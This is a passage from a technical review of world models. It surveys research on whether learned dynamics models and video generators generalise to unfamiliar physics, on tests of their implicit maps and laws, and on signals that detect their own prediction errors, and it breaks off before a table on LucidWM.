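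An imitation policy with no world model learned to copy recorded actions, with further training on the same varied worlds. On OGBench-Cube, it succeeded 93.9% of the time within the training range and 80.3% under two changes, compared with 86.4% and 80.4% for the memory model. High success in a changed world is therefore not, by itself, evidence that an agent can predict the changed physics.

Predictions for real robots improved much less. On recorded episodes from a scene left out of training, a memory from the same scene reduced a large robot model's error by 1.3% on average, and a memory from a different scene raised it by 0.7%.

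### New values and new combinations

Kang, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *How Far Is Video Generation from World Model*, trained video generators to continue a clip from its first few frames, without any actions as input. The clips came from a simulator of flat shapes that move and collide by exact laws. They compared how the generators handled values outside the training range with how they handled new combinations of familiar values.

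In the simplest tests, balls rolled at constant speed, collided or fell along a curve. The models predicted new examples within the training range almost perfectly. For balls of unfamiliar size and speed, the velocity error was about ten times as large. Larger models and more data hardly reduced it. The frozen autoencoder could accurately reproduce videos of these unfamiliar balls, so the error came mainly from the prediction.

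Predictions were much better for new combinations of objects. Kang and colleagues built scenes from eight kinds of object, then trained models on some sets of objects and tested them on others. Human judges found 67% of the generated videos physically wrong when training used 6 sets and 10% when it used 60, though the number of training videos had also grown tenfold.

The errors suggested that the models imitate the nearest training example instead of applying a rule. A model trained only on slow and fast balls tended to make a medium-speed ball slow or fast. In another test, the training data contained fast balls moving in both directions. Given a slow ball rolling right, the model sometimes made it turn around and roll left, perhaps because a reversed clip was the closest match. Colour most influenced which examples counted as near, followed by size, speed and shape. A model that had seen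 red balls and blue squares would turn a blue ball into a blue square.

Wang and colleagues found something similar when they decoded AdaJEPA's rollouts. A red block came out grey, as in training, and a new shape came out as the most similar familiar one. But the decoder had trained only on grey blocks and familiar shapes, so the substitutions could have come from it rather than from the world model. The planning results better support the idea that varied training data helps. With 16,000 recordings in total, a model trained on four shapes succeeded with unseen shapes 36% of the time without retraining, against 29% for models trained on a single shape.

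Xue, Chen and colleagues (2026) extended this kind of test to videos that depend on actions in *ACWM-Phys*. Their diffusion model receives one frame and a sequence of actions, and predicts the whole video. They trained it separately in each of eight simulated environments. For six of these, the table gives the squared error over the moving parts of the picture, multiplied by 1,000.

| Environment | Shift | Familiar | Unfamiliar |
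|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing cubes | New positions or numbers of cubes | 11.4 | 7.5 |
| Two-jointed arm | Excluded goal areas | 5.6 | 8.9 |
| Pouring water | Much more or less water | 11.8 | 14.2 |
| Pushing a rope | Longer rope | 2.6 | 12.9 |
| Seven-jointed arm | Wider joint range | 13.5 | 53.8 |
| Moving a cloth | Different cloth size | 63.7 | 93.7 |

Xue and colleagues conclude that simple geometric tasks transfer well and that complex arms and cloth transfer badly. This holds for the absolute increase in error, but the rope had the largest relative increase, about fivefold. The cubes' error fell under the shift, so the unfamiliar videos must have been easier in some respect. Comparing two test sets always mixes the effect of the shift with differences in difficulty.

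Increasing model size from about 200 million to 800 million parameters cut the seven-jointed arm's overall error by 32% on unfamiliar videos and 18% on familiar ones. This disagrees with Kang and colleagues' result, perhaps because their distribution shift was larger. The arm's unfamiliar joint range includes the familiar one and is only about a third wider, while Kang and colleagues chose sizes and speeds entirely outside the training range.

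Some serious mistakes also produce little pixel error. In predictions for unfamiliar scenes, a cube sometimes vanished, and part of the poured water disappeared. A missing cube may cover few pixels, but a planner that has to move it would have nothing to push. Xue and colleagues did not test planning, so the effect on control is unknown.

### A task missing from training

Alrasheed and colleagues report the most favourable result. They also tested their four encoders on opening a window, a task missing from every predictor's training data. The table compares the results on this task with those on the two familiar tasks. It also gives a linear probe's error in estimating the object's position from the encoding of the true future and from a five-step rollout.

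| Encoder | Error, true future | Error, rollout | Familiar tasks | Window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2.1 | 8.6 mm | 19.2 mm | 59 of 60 | 35 of 40 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 8.3 mm | 14.5 mm | 58 of 60 | 34 of 40 |
| VideoPrism | 16.6 mm | 24.1 mm | 19 of 60 | 5 of 40 |
| VideoMAEv2 | 15.8 mm | 22.3 mm | 21 of 60 | 0 of 40 |

Both V-JEPA models kept nearly 90% of their success on the new task. The gap between them and the other two encoders is far too large to be chance, and it must come from the encoders, since all four used the same predictor design and planner. However, the encoders differed in their training videos as well as their training objectives.

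The window task was fairly close to the training data. The simulator, the arm and the effect of each action on the arm were the same, and only the object and its motion were new. The planner also had a lot of help, since it followed intermediate pictures from an expert's successful attempt, looked five steps ahead and replanned every three. It may have needed little more than a correct prediction of the arm's own movement to get from one picture to the next.

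Alrasheed and colleagues showed how much this help can matter by replacing the trained predictor with one that had random weights. With V-JEPA 2 and clean images, the planner still closed the door in 27 of 30 episodes, compared with 28 for the trained predictor, so success on that task is not evidence that the model had learned any dynamics. Learned dynamics were essential in other cases. The trained predictor opened the drawer every time, while the random one never did. With V-JEPA 2.1 in simulated snow, the trained predictor closed the door in 28 of 30 episodes and the random one in none.

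They report no such control for the window. The result is good evidence that V-JEPA's latent states remain useful for a new object, but weaker evidence that the learned dynamics transferred.

The position errors don't explain the success rates either. After five predicted steps, V-JEPA 2.1's error was only about 3 millimetres smaller than VideoMAEv2's, yet it succeeded almost three times as often on the familiar tasks. Its predictor added more error than VideoMAEv2's, 10.5 millimetres against 6.5, but its total error was lower because its encoder was better. Part of the gap in success rates may come from differences in how closely latent distances match real progress, a mismatch that DA-LeWM was designed to reduce.

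## What models predict about street maps, orbits and tipping points

Researchers can also test a model without examining its internals, by checking whether all its predictions could be true of a single world. Suppose a navigation model sends two taxis through the same intersection from the same direction. It turns one left but treats a left turn as impossible for the other. No street map allows both predictions, so the model can't be following one consistently.

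Testing a model's predictions avoids a problem with probes, which may find information that the model never uses. But a wrong prediction doesn't show which part of the model failed. The test also requires predictions that people can read, so the main examples are transformers that output symbols and generators that output video, not JEPAs.

### A street map learned from taxi rides

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for rides between Manhattan's 4,580 intersections. Nearly every next turn the models predicted was legal, and they usually found the shortest route.

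A model's legal moves are weak evidence that it has learned a map. Vafa and colleagues show this with a version of Connect 4 in which two players drop discs into a board of seven columns and a thousand rows until it is full. A program that picks columns at random, without tracking the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

A stricter test uses the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a classic result about systems with finitely many states. Any two different states allow different sequences of future moves, though the difference may appear only many moves later. This gives two checks:

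- Compression: if two routes end at the same corner, the model should accept the same continuations after both.
- Distinction: if two routes end at different corners, the model should accept some continuations after one that it rejects after the other.

The taxi models did badly on these checks. The street map that Vafa and colleagues reconstructed from the models' routes contained nonexistent flyovers and streets with impossible orientations. The models' route-finding also broke down when the researchers forced detours.

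Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) dispute part of this conclusion in *World Modeling in Transformers*. They found an accurate map inside the model trained on random walks through the city. In 200 test scenes, they edited the activations to move the taxi's encoded position to another corner near the goal. The model then chose the right move for the new corner 93% of the time, compared with 8% when they inserted the encoding of a random corner. By the standard used earlier, the model both encodes the taxi's position on the map and uses it to choose moves.

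The model makes illegal turns mostly when its encoding of that position fails. It encodes thousands of intersections in a few hundred dimensions, so their codes overlap. On a long ride with the goal still far away, which was very rare in training, the signal for the true corner weakens and the signal for another corner can become stronger. The model then makes a turn that would be legal at that other corner. Many of these mix-ups are harmless because corners with the same legal turns have similar codes.

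Failing the compression check doesn't show whether a model has a bad map or has lost track of its position. Beckmann and colleagues inspected 146 pairs of routes, with both routes in each pair ending at the same corner. The activations identified the correct corner after both routes in every pair, including the 94 pairs that failed the check. Moving the goal further away, without changing the routes, cut the compression score from 0.98 to 0.17.

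Vafa and colleagues' conclusion holds up much better for models trained on shortest routes. In the table, a corner counts as identified if its code can be read from the activations with at least 90% accuracy. In the detour test, the researchers usually replaced the model's choice with the legal move to which it gave the lowest probability.

| Training routes | Corners identified | Rides with no illegal turn | Detours completed | Compression |
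|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 12.7% | 71.7% | 0.0% | 0.10 |
| Shortest, with noise | 17.1% | 74.7% | 0.2% | 0.05 |
| Random walks | 99.6% | 91.5% | 63.1% | 0.52 |
| Random walks, narrower network | 99.7% | 96.7% | 77.5% | 0.52 |

The choice of training routes therefore matters far more than the share of legal turns would suggest. Shortest routes rarely show what happens after a wrong turn, so a model can predict them well without having learned most of the streets. The narrower network also completes more detours than the wider one, although corners are about equally readable in both.

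Finally, Beckmann and colleagues added the correct position to the random-walk model's activations after every move. The share of rides with no illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, so losing track of position explains most of the illegal turns. But the share of detours completed rose only from 63.1% to 71.9%, so most detour failures remain unexplained.

### Orbits without a law of gravity

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a transformer that predicts orbits has learned Newton's laws. They trained it on simulated coordinates of planets and their suns, and it accurately predicted orbits in solar systems that were not in its training data. They then trained it further, on a small dataset, to predict the force on a planet.

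The model predicted forces poorly, though a few examples should have been enough for it to predict them well if it had organised its predictions around Newton's laws. When the researchers searched for a formula to describe its force predictions, the formulas they found did not resemble Newton's laws and varied with the part of the data they used.

The general method, which they call an inductive bias probe, measures how a model fills gaps after training on a few examples. In the simplest version, the researchers give every state a random label, 0 or 1, and train the model on part of the data. They then compare its answers m(x) and m(x') for pairs of new inputs:

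respecting state = P(m(x) = m(x') | same state)

distinguishing state = 1 − P(m(x) = m(x') | different states)

A model that gives the same answer to every input scores 1 and 0. A model that tracked the states and had enough examples would score 1 and about 0.5, because two random labels differ half the time.

Othello models tended to treat two positions alike if both positions allowed the same next moves. The models may still represent the board internally, since the random-walk taxi model also groups street corners by their legal turns, yet can tell nearly all of them apart.

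The orbit result is easier to understand given that there are two ways to predict an orbit. Johannes Kepler fitted an ellipse to past positions, which requires no forces. Isaac Newton's method needs only the recent past. If x is the planet's position relative to the sun, M the sun's mass and G the gravitational constant, then approximately

x(t + Δt) = 2x(t) − x(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt²,  with  a(t) = −GM · x(t) / |x(t)|³.

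A transformer with a long record of past positions can use Kepler's method without computing the acceleration a. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), a reply to the orbit study, argues that inductive biases influence which world model a transformer learns. The length of the record is plausibly one such bias. A model that can use only the last few positions can't easily fit an ellipse, so it would probably learn something closer to Newton's method.

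The force test may also be slightly unfair. A planet's acceleration towards its sun hardly depends on its own mass, but the force on it is proportional to that mass. Training on orbits therefore gives a model almost no information about planets' masses, much as images in PokeWorld gave little information about stiffness. This lack of information could explain errors in the size of the force, but not a formula that looks nothing like Newton's.

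### Tipping points

Orbits change smoothly with the starting position, but near a tipping point a tiny change decides what happens. A box stays on a table if slightly less than half its length overhangs the edge, and falls if slightly more does. In *The Flip Test*, Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026) used such cases to test 11 video generators.

The FlipTest benchmark has 300 pairs of nearly identical pictures with opposite outcomes. Of these, 150 pairs come from a physics simulator and show, for example, a ball slightly too wide for a pipe and one just narrow enough to fit. The other 150 pairs are "real" scenes, but only 59 of their 300 pictures come from filmed events. The rest are edited photographs or synthetic stills. Each generator receives one picture and a prompt that names both possible outcomes but not the rule that determines which one occurs. Two AI judges then classify the outcome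 shown in the generated video.

A generator solves a pair only if it gets both pictures right. One that always makes the box fall is right about half the pictures but scores 0 on pairs, because every pair contains a box that should stay. More generally, suppose a generator ignores the difference between the two pictures and shows a fall with probability p each time. Then

P(both right) = p(1 − p),  P(both wrong) = p(1 − p),  P(same outcome twice) = p² + (1 − p)².

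A generator that guesses at random, choosing one outcome with probability p = 0.5, solves 25% of pairs. With p = 0.9, it solves only 9%, although its guesses don't depend on the boxes in either case. A score below 25% therefore suggests a strong preference for one outcome.

The best generator, Google's Gemini Omni Flash 1.1, solved 31.3% of real pairs and 5.3% of simulated ones, an average of 18.3%. No generator exceeded 5.3% on simulated pairs. Larger models, newer models, and models trained for physics or robotics did little better than the others. The table shows the number of pairs with each result.

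| | Both right | Same outcome twice | Both wrong | Unclear or disputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Omni Flash 1.1, simulated | 8 | 100 | 4 | 38 |
| Gemini Omni Flash 1.1, real | 47 | 86 | 4 | 13 |
| All 11 generators, simulated | 60 | 857 | 42 | 691 |
| All 11 generators, real | 307 | 912 | 55 | 376 |

If generators ignored the difference between the two pictures, they would get both right about as often as both wrong. This is roughly what happened on the simulated pairs. On real pairs, the generators got both right more than five times as often as both wrong, so when they changed the outcome, they usually changed it in the right direction. The claim that video generators don't use the decisive detail therefore fits the simulated scenes much better than the real ones. Real pictures often contain more obvious clues, such as a ring that is clearly wider than its post.

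### Controls, sweeps and a ruler

A generator could also pass by changing its prediction after any small change to the picture. To rule this out, Luo and colleagues made sets of four simulated pictures, equally spaced along the quantity that decides the outcome. The tipping point lay between the second and third pictures, so only that middle step should change the outcome. They subtracted the rate of changed outcomes on the outer steps from the rate on the middle step. The result was between −0.07 and +0.07 for every video generator, indistinguishable from zero. Gemini 3.6 Flash, a vision-language model that answers questions about pictures in text, scored +0.46.

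They then tested three of the generators on finer sweeps, with 30 pictures per scene. The share of videos showing the event was nearly the same on both sides of the tipping point, even far from it. The generators are therefore unlikely to be merely misplacing the tipping point or blurring it. The autoencoder that compresses the picture is also unlikely to be the main problem, because compression might hide a gap of a few millimetres but should preserve the large differences at the ends of a sweep.

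The pictures contain the necessary information. Gemini 4 Argon, another vision-language model, solved 87.3% of real pairs by answering directly. When it could write code to measure distances in the picture, it solved 93.3%, and it made only three mistakes on the 480 sweep pictures. Luo and colleagues also had it rebuild the scene in a physics simulator after measuring, but this changed only 4 of 761 answers, so the difficulty in these scenes is measuring accurately rather than working out the physics.

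Drawing the outcome is a smaller obstacle than predicting it. When the prompt gave the correct outcome, Gemini Omni Flash 1.1's score rose from 18.3% to 73.7%. Even then, the model failed on 39% of simulated pairs, so drawing accounts for some of the errors.

### What the judges might get wrong

All the FlipTest scores for video depend on AI judges. One of the judges agreed with human labels on 79% of a sample of 600 videos. A video counted as wrong if either judge found it unclear or the two disagreed. These rules lower every generator's score, but they can't explain the failure on simulated pairs. The best generator scored 60.7% on those same pairs when the prompt included the outcome, so a judge can recognise a correct pair. That experiment used only one judge, which raises the score slightly. On real pairs without the outcome in the prompt, using one judge would have raised the same generator's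 score only from 31.3% to 34.7%.

Judging errors matter more for the test with four pictures. If judges misread each video independently with probability e, the measured difference between the two rates is the true difference multiplied by (1 − 2e)². With e = 21%, a true difference of 0.46 would be measured as about 0.15. The vision-language model answered in text and needed no judge, so its lead over the generators is probably smaller than it looks. But 0.15 is still about twice the best generator's score.

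*World Models' Last Exam in Physics* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) relies less on an AI judge. It tracks objects in generated videos and checks relationships that hold at any picture scale. For example, a ball thrown at 45 degrees should rise a quarter as high as it travels, and two equally long pendulums should swing at the same rate even if their weights differ. An AI model still checks that the objects stay visible and consistent. The best of eight generators scored 57.8 out of 100 on 40 tasks.

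This benchmark and FlipTest measure different failures. A prediction that a box falls with the correct acceleration would do well on a physics measurement even if the box should have stayed on the table.

### Accidents that turn into routine

FlipTest uses still pictures, so a generator gets no information from motion. In *Dreaming in Distribution*, Peddi, Shanmugam and colleagues (2026) gave four generators videos of real accidents, such as a child starting to stumble. They cut each video at the point where the accident had become unavoidable and asked the generators to continue it. Human reviewers compared the continuations with what really happened.

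In a second condition, the prompt included an alert about the coming accident, which a vision-language model wrote from the same footage up to the cut. The table gives the share of continuations that showed the real event, excluding those the reviewers couldn't decide on.

| Generator | Humans, no alert | Humans, alert | AI judge, alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan-2.7 | 14.0% | 62.2% | 13.2% |
| Wan-VACE | 6.8% | 19.4% | 5.7% |
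| Cosmos3-Super | 10.0% | 16.2% | 5.7% |
| PixVerse | 8.3% | 9.3% | 2.8% |

Without an alert, the generators' continuations usually returned to routine activity. A viewer could work out everything in the alert from the footage, so its effect on Wan-2.7 suggests that this generator can draw the accident but doesn't predict it from the footage alone. The size of the effect is uncertain, since Wan-2.7's result with the alert has a 95% interval of 46% to 78%. PixVerse hardly improved with the alert, and Wan-VACE's continuations showed the accident more often but looked realistic less often. Even a perfect predictor might score below 100%, because a fall can unfold in more than one way.

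The last column shows that automated judges can be unreliable, since the AI judge missed almost all of Wan-2.7's improvement. On a separate set of reviewed videos, it agreed with the human verdict 76.7% of the time, slightly less than the 78.3% it would have reached by always answering "different outcome". Peddi and colleagues therefore use it only to rank generators.

Li, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *TAILOR*, found a similar bias towards familiar events in tool use. They asked image and video generators to show ordinary tools, unusual tools that would work (such as a coin used as a screwdriver) and tools that couldn't work. The generators performed worse on the unusual tools than on the ordinary ones, and worst on the tools that couldn't work. They often reverted to a familiar interaction even when the prompt described the outcome. Descriptions helped a great deal in FlipTest, but both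 outcomes there were ordinary. They may help much less when the outcome is rare in the training videos.

### The right law from the wrong starting point

A wrong prediction can come from a wrong estimate of the starting state as well as from wrong dynamics. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?*, separated the two by testing whether video generators can learn how a hanging lamp swings when an earthquake shakes the ceiling. The lamp's angle θ follows

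θ'' + 2ζωθ' + ω² sin θ = −(u''/L) cos θ,

where u is the ceiling's displacement, L sets the lamp's natural period, ω is its natural frequency and ζ its damping. Before further training, none of the six generators produced a normal swing in any of 60 tests. The researchers then trained them on 5,206 simulated videos, using only the standard video-generation objective.

A real pendulum takes slightly longer to complete a wide swing than a narrow one. The period is roughly proportional to 1 + θ₀²/16, where θ₀ is the widest angle in radians. A swing of 60 degrees takes 7.1% longer than one of 10 degrees. In the training videos, this effect made up only 0.74% of the swing's squared displacement.

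Li, Wang and colleagues gave the generators two seconds of footage of a swinging lamp and had them continue it with the ceiling at rest. Five of the six reproduced the longer period of wider swings. They might have copied it from the footage, so the researchers substituted a fake swing whose period doesn't depend on its width, and the effect shrank only a little.

When the generators got only a single picture of a lamp held at a wide angle, Wan reproduced the effect in three of four runs. Hunyuan left the lamp hanging motionless at 60 degrees, although it swung the lamp correctly when given two seconds of motion. It had evidently learned the dynamics but couldn't start the motion from an unfamiliar pose.

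The generators also did more than copy the nearest training example, the behaviour Kang and colleagues had observed in simpler tests. Training used lamps with L between 0.81 and 1.51 metres. For lamps of 0.70 and 1.76 metres, the lengths implied by Wan's swings had a median error of at most 6.3%, while the nearest training lengths were 14–17% off. These extrapolations are modest and seem to depend on the generators' earlier training on ordinary video. Two smaller networks trained only on the lamp videos extrapolated in at most half of the cases.

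Sudden events were harder. When Wan also learned to predict a block that rocks on the floor, it reproduced the slow rocking but largely missed the impacts. In its predictions, the block lost only about a third as much speed at each impact as it should have, and this fraction stayed below half even when the model was given the true recent past.

### Chains of events

Impacts matter most when one event triggers the next. *A Plausible Future Is Not a Causal Future* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces CausalCascade, a benchmark of 50 simulated scenes in which, for example, a rolling ball knocks over an object that then sets off something else. The benchmark compares videos from nine open generators with the simulations. An automated evaluator answers questions about which events happened and in what order. A separate score, from 0 to 1, measures how much the moving regions in the generated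 and simulated videos overlap, frame by frame.

When the prompt described only the starting scene, the average event score was 0.19 and the average overlap was 0.04. When the prompt described the main events of the chain, the averages rose to 0.33 and 0.07. Describing the events therefore helped the generators produce more of them but hardly helped them reproduce the motion. Stretching and shifting the videos in time to fit the simulation raised the overlap only to 0.10.

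The overlap score is very strict for such scenes, because even a good predictor can diverge from the simulation after a slightly different first collision. Rerunning the simulator from a slightly changed start would show how high a score is realistic. The generators also did badly on the event questions, which are less sensitive to these small differences.

Li, Xu and colleagues also removed, moved or resized one object, or changed its mass, and generated the video again. A good model should change only the motion that depends on that object. The generators rarely produced the right changes, and they often altered motion that should have stayed the same. Some of the unwanted changes may be random, since a generator that starts from noise can produce different videos from the same input.

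In an audit of 90 generated videos, the first mistake in 84.4% of them was that an object changed or disappeared, or an expected event never took place. In the other 15.6%, the first mistake was in how events caused one another, in their order or in the final outcome. This pattern is partly unavoidable, because if the first event never happens, the first mistake can't come later. Still, these generators mostly fail before errors can build up over a long chain of events.

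### Why probes find physics that predictions lack

These failures seem to conflict with the results of Esmati and colleagues, whose probes of video generators distinguished possible videos from impossible ones about 80% of the time. One of those generators was related to the Wan model that solved 14% of FlipTest pairs, but was older and smaller.

Differences between the tasks explain much of the conflict. The probes received activations from a complete video that contained the violation, such as an object vanishing between two frames. In FlipTest, the model has only the first frame and must measure a distance and work out what follows. Both outcomes also look plausible. A video of a box falling looks almost the same whether the box's centre of mass is 3 centimetres inside the table's edge or 3 centimetres past it. A signal that detects vanishing objects might not respond to that difference.

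Timing may add to the gap. The probes did well halfway through the removal of noise, when the rough motion is already visible. The model determines whether the box falls at an earlier stage, when the video is almost pure noise and only the first frame and the prompt indicate what should happen. So a generator can become very good at completing a half-visible fall without learning to predict when a box will fall.

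The lamp experiments are the best evidence that a model can have one of the two abilities without the other, because the same trained model followed the pendulum's law when given two seconds of motion but failed when given one frame. But missing motion information can't be the whole explanation, because the accident videos did show motion and the generators still went back to producing routine events. The bias toward common outcomes is probably a separate problem.

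It is unclear whether the generators fail to compute the decisive distance or compute it but don't use it. The method Beckmann and colleagues used on the taxi model could help answer this. One could train a probe to read a box's overhang from a generator's activations, then edit that value in the activations and see whether the box falls.

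## Can a world model signal its own errors?

A simulator or a human judge can show that a prediction was wrong, but a robot choosing between plans has neither. It needs a warning signal that rises when a prediction is likely to fail.

A world model can't easily signal its own errors because a wrong latent state can look like a correct one. Suppose a model predicts that a puck will slide 2 metres across a table, but someone has waxed the table and the puck will really slide 3. Pucks often stopped at 2 metres in the training data, so the predicted latent state looks ordinary. The encoder can compute the correct latent state only after the puck has stopped, and by then the agent has already acted.

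*MEND* (Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast et al., 2026) distinguishes two kinds of error. In the first, no action could lead from the current state to the predicted one, as when a puck is predicted to pass through a wall. In the second, the predicted state could follow, but only from a different action than the one the model was given. Predicting that the puck will stop at 2 metres on the waxed table is an error of the second kind, because a gentler push would stop it there. A detector that only checks whether a predicted state is possible will miss this error.

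### The main signals

To measure disagreement, researchers train several dynamics networks on the same data from different random starting weights. They then give all the networks the same latent state and action and compute how far apart the predictions are. The networks learn the same answer where data are plentiful but extrapolate differently where data are missing. However, they can agree on a wrong answer. For the two identical-looking kinds of table described earlier, where the puck glides either 1 metre or 2, networks that minimise squared error will all predict 1.5 metres.

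The spread of a single model's predicted distribution, measured as variance or entropy, can serve as an error signal. This works better on the two tables, because the model can put half the probability on each distance. But training does not control the spread on inputs unlike any in the training data, so it may be small there.

A distance check measures how far a latent state lies from those in the training data. Wen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Lucid Dreaming for World Models*, point out that such checks receive the state but not the action. A distance check would therefore miss an unusually hard push on a puck in a familiar state.

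One consistency check decodes a predicted latent state into a picture, encodes the picture again and compares the two latent states. A large difference suggests that the prediction matches no picture the model can represent. JEPAs can't use this check without an added decoder.

The usual score for a detector is the AUROC, the probability that the detector ranks a randomly chosen failure above a randomly chosen success. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

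### One signal for each stage

Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, trained a model with 350 million parameters on 200 simulated control tasks. It follows the design of Dreamer 4, a successor to DreamerV3 that generates video. They use "hallucination" for a prediction that looks plausible but departs from what really happens, and they trace it to three stages of the model:

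- The encoder and decoder can misrepresent the scene. Given an unfamiliar maze, they may redraw it with the walls of a maze from training.
- The dynamics can ignore the action and predict an average future.
- A long rollout can include an impossible event, such as a ball in Pong that jumps back into play after a point.

The signal for the encoder and decoder is the round-trip difference described above. For the dynamics, Hansen and Wang measure how much the model's estimate of the next state changes between denoising steps. For long rollouts, they run the denoising from several random seeds and measure how much the results vary. Fast scenes raise all three signals, so Hansen and Wang divide each signal by the scene's usual amount of motion.

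On about 9,000 held-out sequences, each signal had a rank correlation of about −0.80 with rollout quality, measured as the improvement over repeating the last frame. The table gives AUROCs for two kinds of failure.

| Signal | Action ignored | Rollout no better than a repeated frame |
|---|---|---|
| Round-trip difference | 0.887 | 0.919 |
| Instability during noise removal | 0.868 | 0.939 |
| Variation between seeds | 0.873 | 0.934 |
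| Scene motion alone | 0.803 | 0.927 |
| Distance from training data | 0.814 | 0.731 |

Scene motion alone detects bad rollouts almost as well as the proposed signals do. When little moves, repeating a frame is already an accurate prediction, so rollouts of slow scenes more easily fail the comparison with a repeated frame. The signals are also larger in slow scenes because they are divided by motion. Part of the agreement between the signals and failure may therefore come from how Hansen and Wang calculate both.

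The AUROCs also seem to reflect differences between whole tasks. A baseline that used only the number of training frames per task scored 0.596 and 0.534. The frame count is the same throughout a task, so this baseline would score exactly 0.5 if the test ranked moments within one task. Knowing which tasks a model predicts badly helps with data collection, but a robot needs to detect which of its current predictions is wrong.

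All these figures come from the training tasks. Hansen and Wang report no AUROC for ten new tasks, but the average round-trip signal on those tasks fell from about 3.8 before the model had any data from them to about 1.1 after further training on them. The signal could still miss the redrawn maze, because a latent state for a familiar maze can remain unchanged after decoding and re-encoding.

The round-trip signal also guided data collection. The agent searched for actions whose predicted outcomes had the highest signal, carried them out and recorded what happened. After 50 such episodes per task and further training, the average planning score on the new tasks rose from 0.276 to 0.325, on a scale from 0 to 1. Using data from random actions instead gave 0.228, and using data from experts or human players gave 0.362. Each score is based on only three episodes per task, so the gain of 0.05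 is uncertain.

Prediction improved much more. On a standard measure of image accuracy, rollouts were 12.5 decibels worse than a repeated frame before the new data and 3.0 decibels better afterwards. But data from random actions made them 2.7 decibels better than a repeated frame, so most of the improvement came from having any data on the new tasks rather than from choosing it well.

### Finding the wrong part of a prediction

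MEND is a detector for models whose latent state has one token for each image patch. Alrasheed and colleagues tested it on DINO-WM in two simulated navigation environments, Wall and PointMaze.

One method takes real pairs of successive latent states, adds random noise to the later one, and trains a network to output the correction that points from the noisy state back to the real one. In use, the network receives the current latent state and the world model's prediction of the next. A long correction means that the prediction is unlike the states that normally follow. The length of the correction for each token shows where the problem is.

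Locating errors is worthwhile because they are concentrated. The most suspicious fifth of the tokens accounted for about a third of the total error in single-step predictions and over 80% deep into a rollout.

| | Wall | PointMaze |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting a wrong prediction (AUROC) | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| The same with a simple Gaussian model | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| Finding the wrong tokens (precision-recall score, chance 0.50) | 0.71 | 0.87 |
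| Change in error after one correction | −6.4% | −3.0% |

A prediction counted as wrong if its error was above the median, so half the predictions were wrong by definition. The AUROC therefore measures how well MEND ranks predictions, but not whether it detects the errors that would make a plan fail.

Correcting predictions was much less successful than finding errors, although nearly every prediction improved slightly. A single correction at the start of a rollout soon lost its effect. Even when Alrasheed and colleagues corrected every step in Wall, the error was only 3.5% lower at the ninth step. The network moves a prediction towards a possible next state, which may not be the correct one. The researchers did not test whether correction improves planning.

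MEND also ignores the action, so it would probably miss the error on the waxed table. Alrasheed and colleagues tried another detector, which infers the action from the predicted change and compares it with the action taken. It scored 0.49 in Wall, no better than chance. The world model had received the action as input, so even its wrong predictions were generally consistent with that action. All the tests of both detectors used the environments that had supplied the training data, so they did not cover a new distribution shift.

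### Rollouts that drift back to familiar states

Disagreement between networks is least reliable as a warning of error over long rollouts. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) studied two versions of the recurrent model behind the Dreamer agents. They trained five extra networks to predict the next latent state and measured their disagreement along 50-step rollouts in four simulated tasks. They also ran the same actions in the simulator to find the true positions of the agent's body.

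Disagreement stayed low in rollouts from familiar states, even as the position error grew. In rollouts from unfamiliar states, it started high but soon fell to the same level, while errors kept accumulating. Berger and colleagues attribute this to an attractor in the latent dynamics, which tends to pull rollouts towards states that are common in training.

Suppose a model has trained only on pucks slower than 2 metres per second, and a rollout starts with one moving at 4. If the latent dynamics quickly slow the predicted puck to 2, all five networks will agree from then on, even though the real puck is still moving much faster.

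The models also predicted higher rewards than the simulator gave, perhaps because the common states came from an agent that was doing well. This matters for Dreamer because its policy learns from such rollouts.

Berger and colleagues describe their plots of the attractor as observations, not definitive findings. They also chose the unfamiliar starting states for their high disagreement, so some of the later fall in disagreement would happen through selection alone. This objection doesn't apply to the familiar starting states, where the error grew without a matching rise in disagreement. The unfamiliar states came from the agent's own rollouts in the training environment, so the study didn't test changed physics or scenery.

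Vakalis (2026), in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, reports a less negative result for DreamerV3. Disagreement ranked errors well near the training data and worse further away. Combining it with a measure of closeness to the training data did not help. Vakalis fixed the combined score in advance and applied it to held-out groups of data. In both tests, it ranked errors less well than disagreement alone, which remained informative.

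Vakalis also found an error that a score for the whole latent state could miss. In Cheetah, a simulated running task, three LeWorldModel checkpoints predicted how a change of action would alter the state five steps later. The predicted change pointed in nearly the right direction overall, with a cosine similarity of 0.85 to 0.89. But the part that determines running speed was nearly perpendicular to the correct direction and 1.7 to 2.6 times too large. For speed, the predictions were worse than assuming the change of action had no effect.

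### Counting the evidence behind a prediction

Wen and colleagues argue that uncertainty estimates computed from a model's prediction stay low in situations the model was not trained on, because a network can produce a sharp prediction for any input. Their alternative, LucidWM, trains the model to also output a measure of the evidence behind each prediction. It works for models such as DreamerV3, whose latent state is a set of variables that each take one of K values.

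For each variable, the network outputs an amount of evidence for every value. If S is the total evidence and W a constant, usually 2, the doubt is

u = W / (W + S).

With evidence worth eight observations, the doubt is 0.2, and with none it is 1. The model then predicts

p = (1 − u) · p̂ + u / K,

where p̂ is the share of the evidence for each value. The more doubt there is, the more evenly the prediction spreads over all values. DreamerV3 in effect fixes u at 0.01, which is equivalent to 198 observations behind every prediction. LucidWM also adds a training penalty on evidence, so that evidence should remain only where real transitions support it.

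Trust in a rollout is the product of (1 − u) over its steps, where u is the doubt at each step and each factor is scaled so that the minimum doubt of 0.01 leaves trust unchanged. Two steps with a doubt of 0.4 each reduce trust to 37%. Trust never rises during a rollout, even if the rollout drifts back to familiar states. This addresses the problem described in *Biased Dreams*, provided that doubt rises when the rollout first goes wrong.

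Wen and colleagues tested LucidWM on four world models. In one test, they opened a maze room that had stayed closed during training. The table gives AUROCs for telling frames of the new room from familiar ones.

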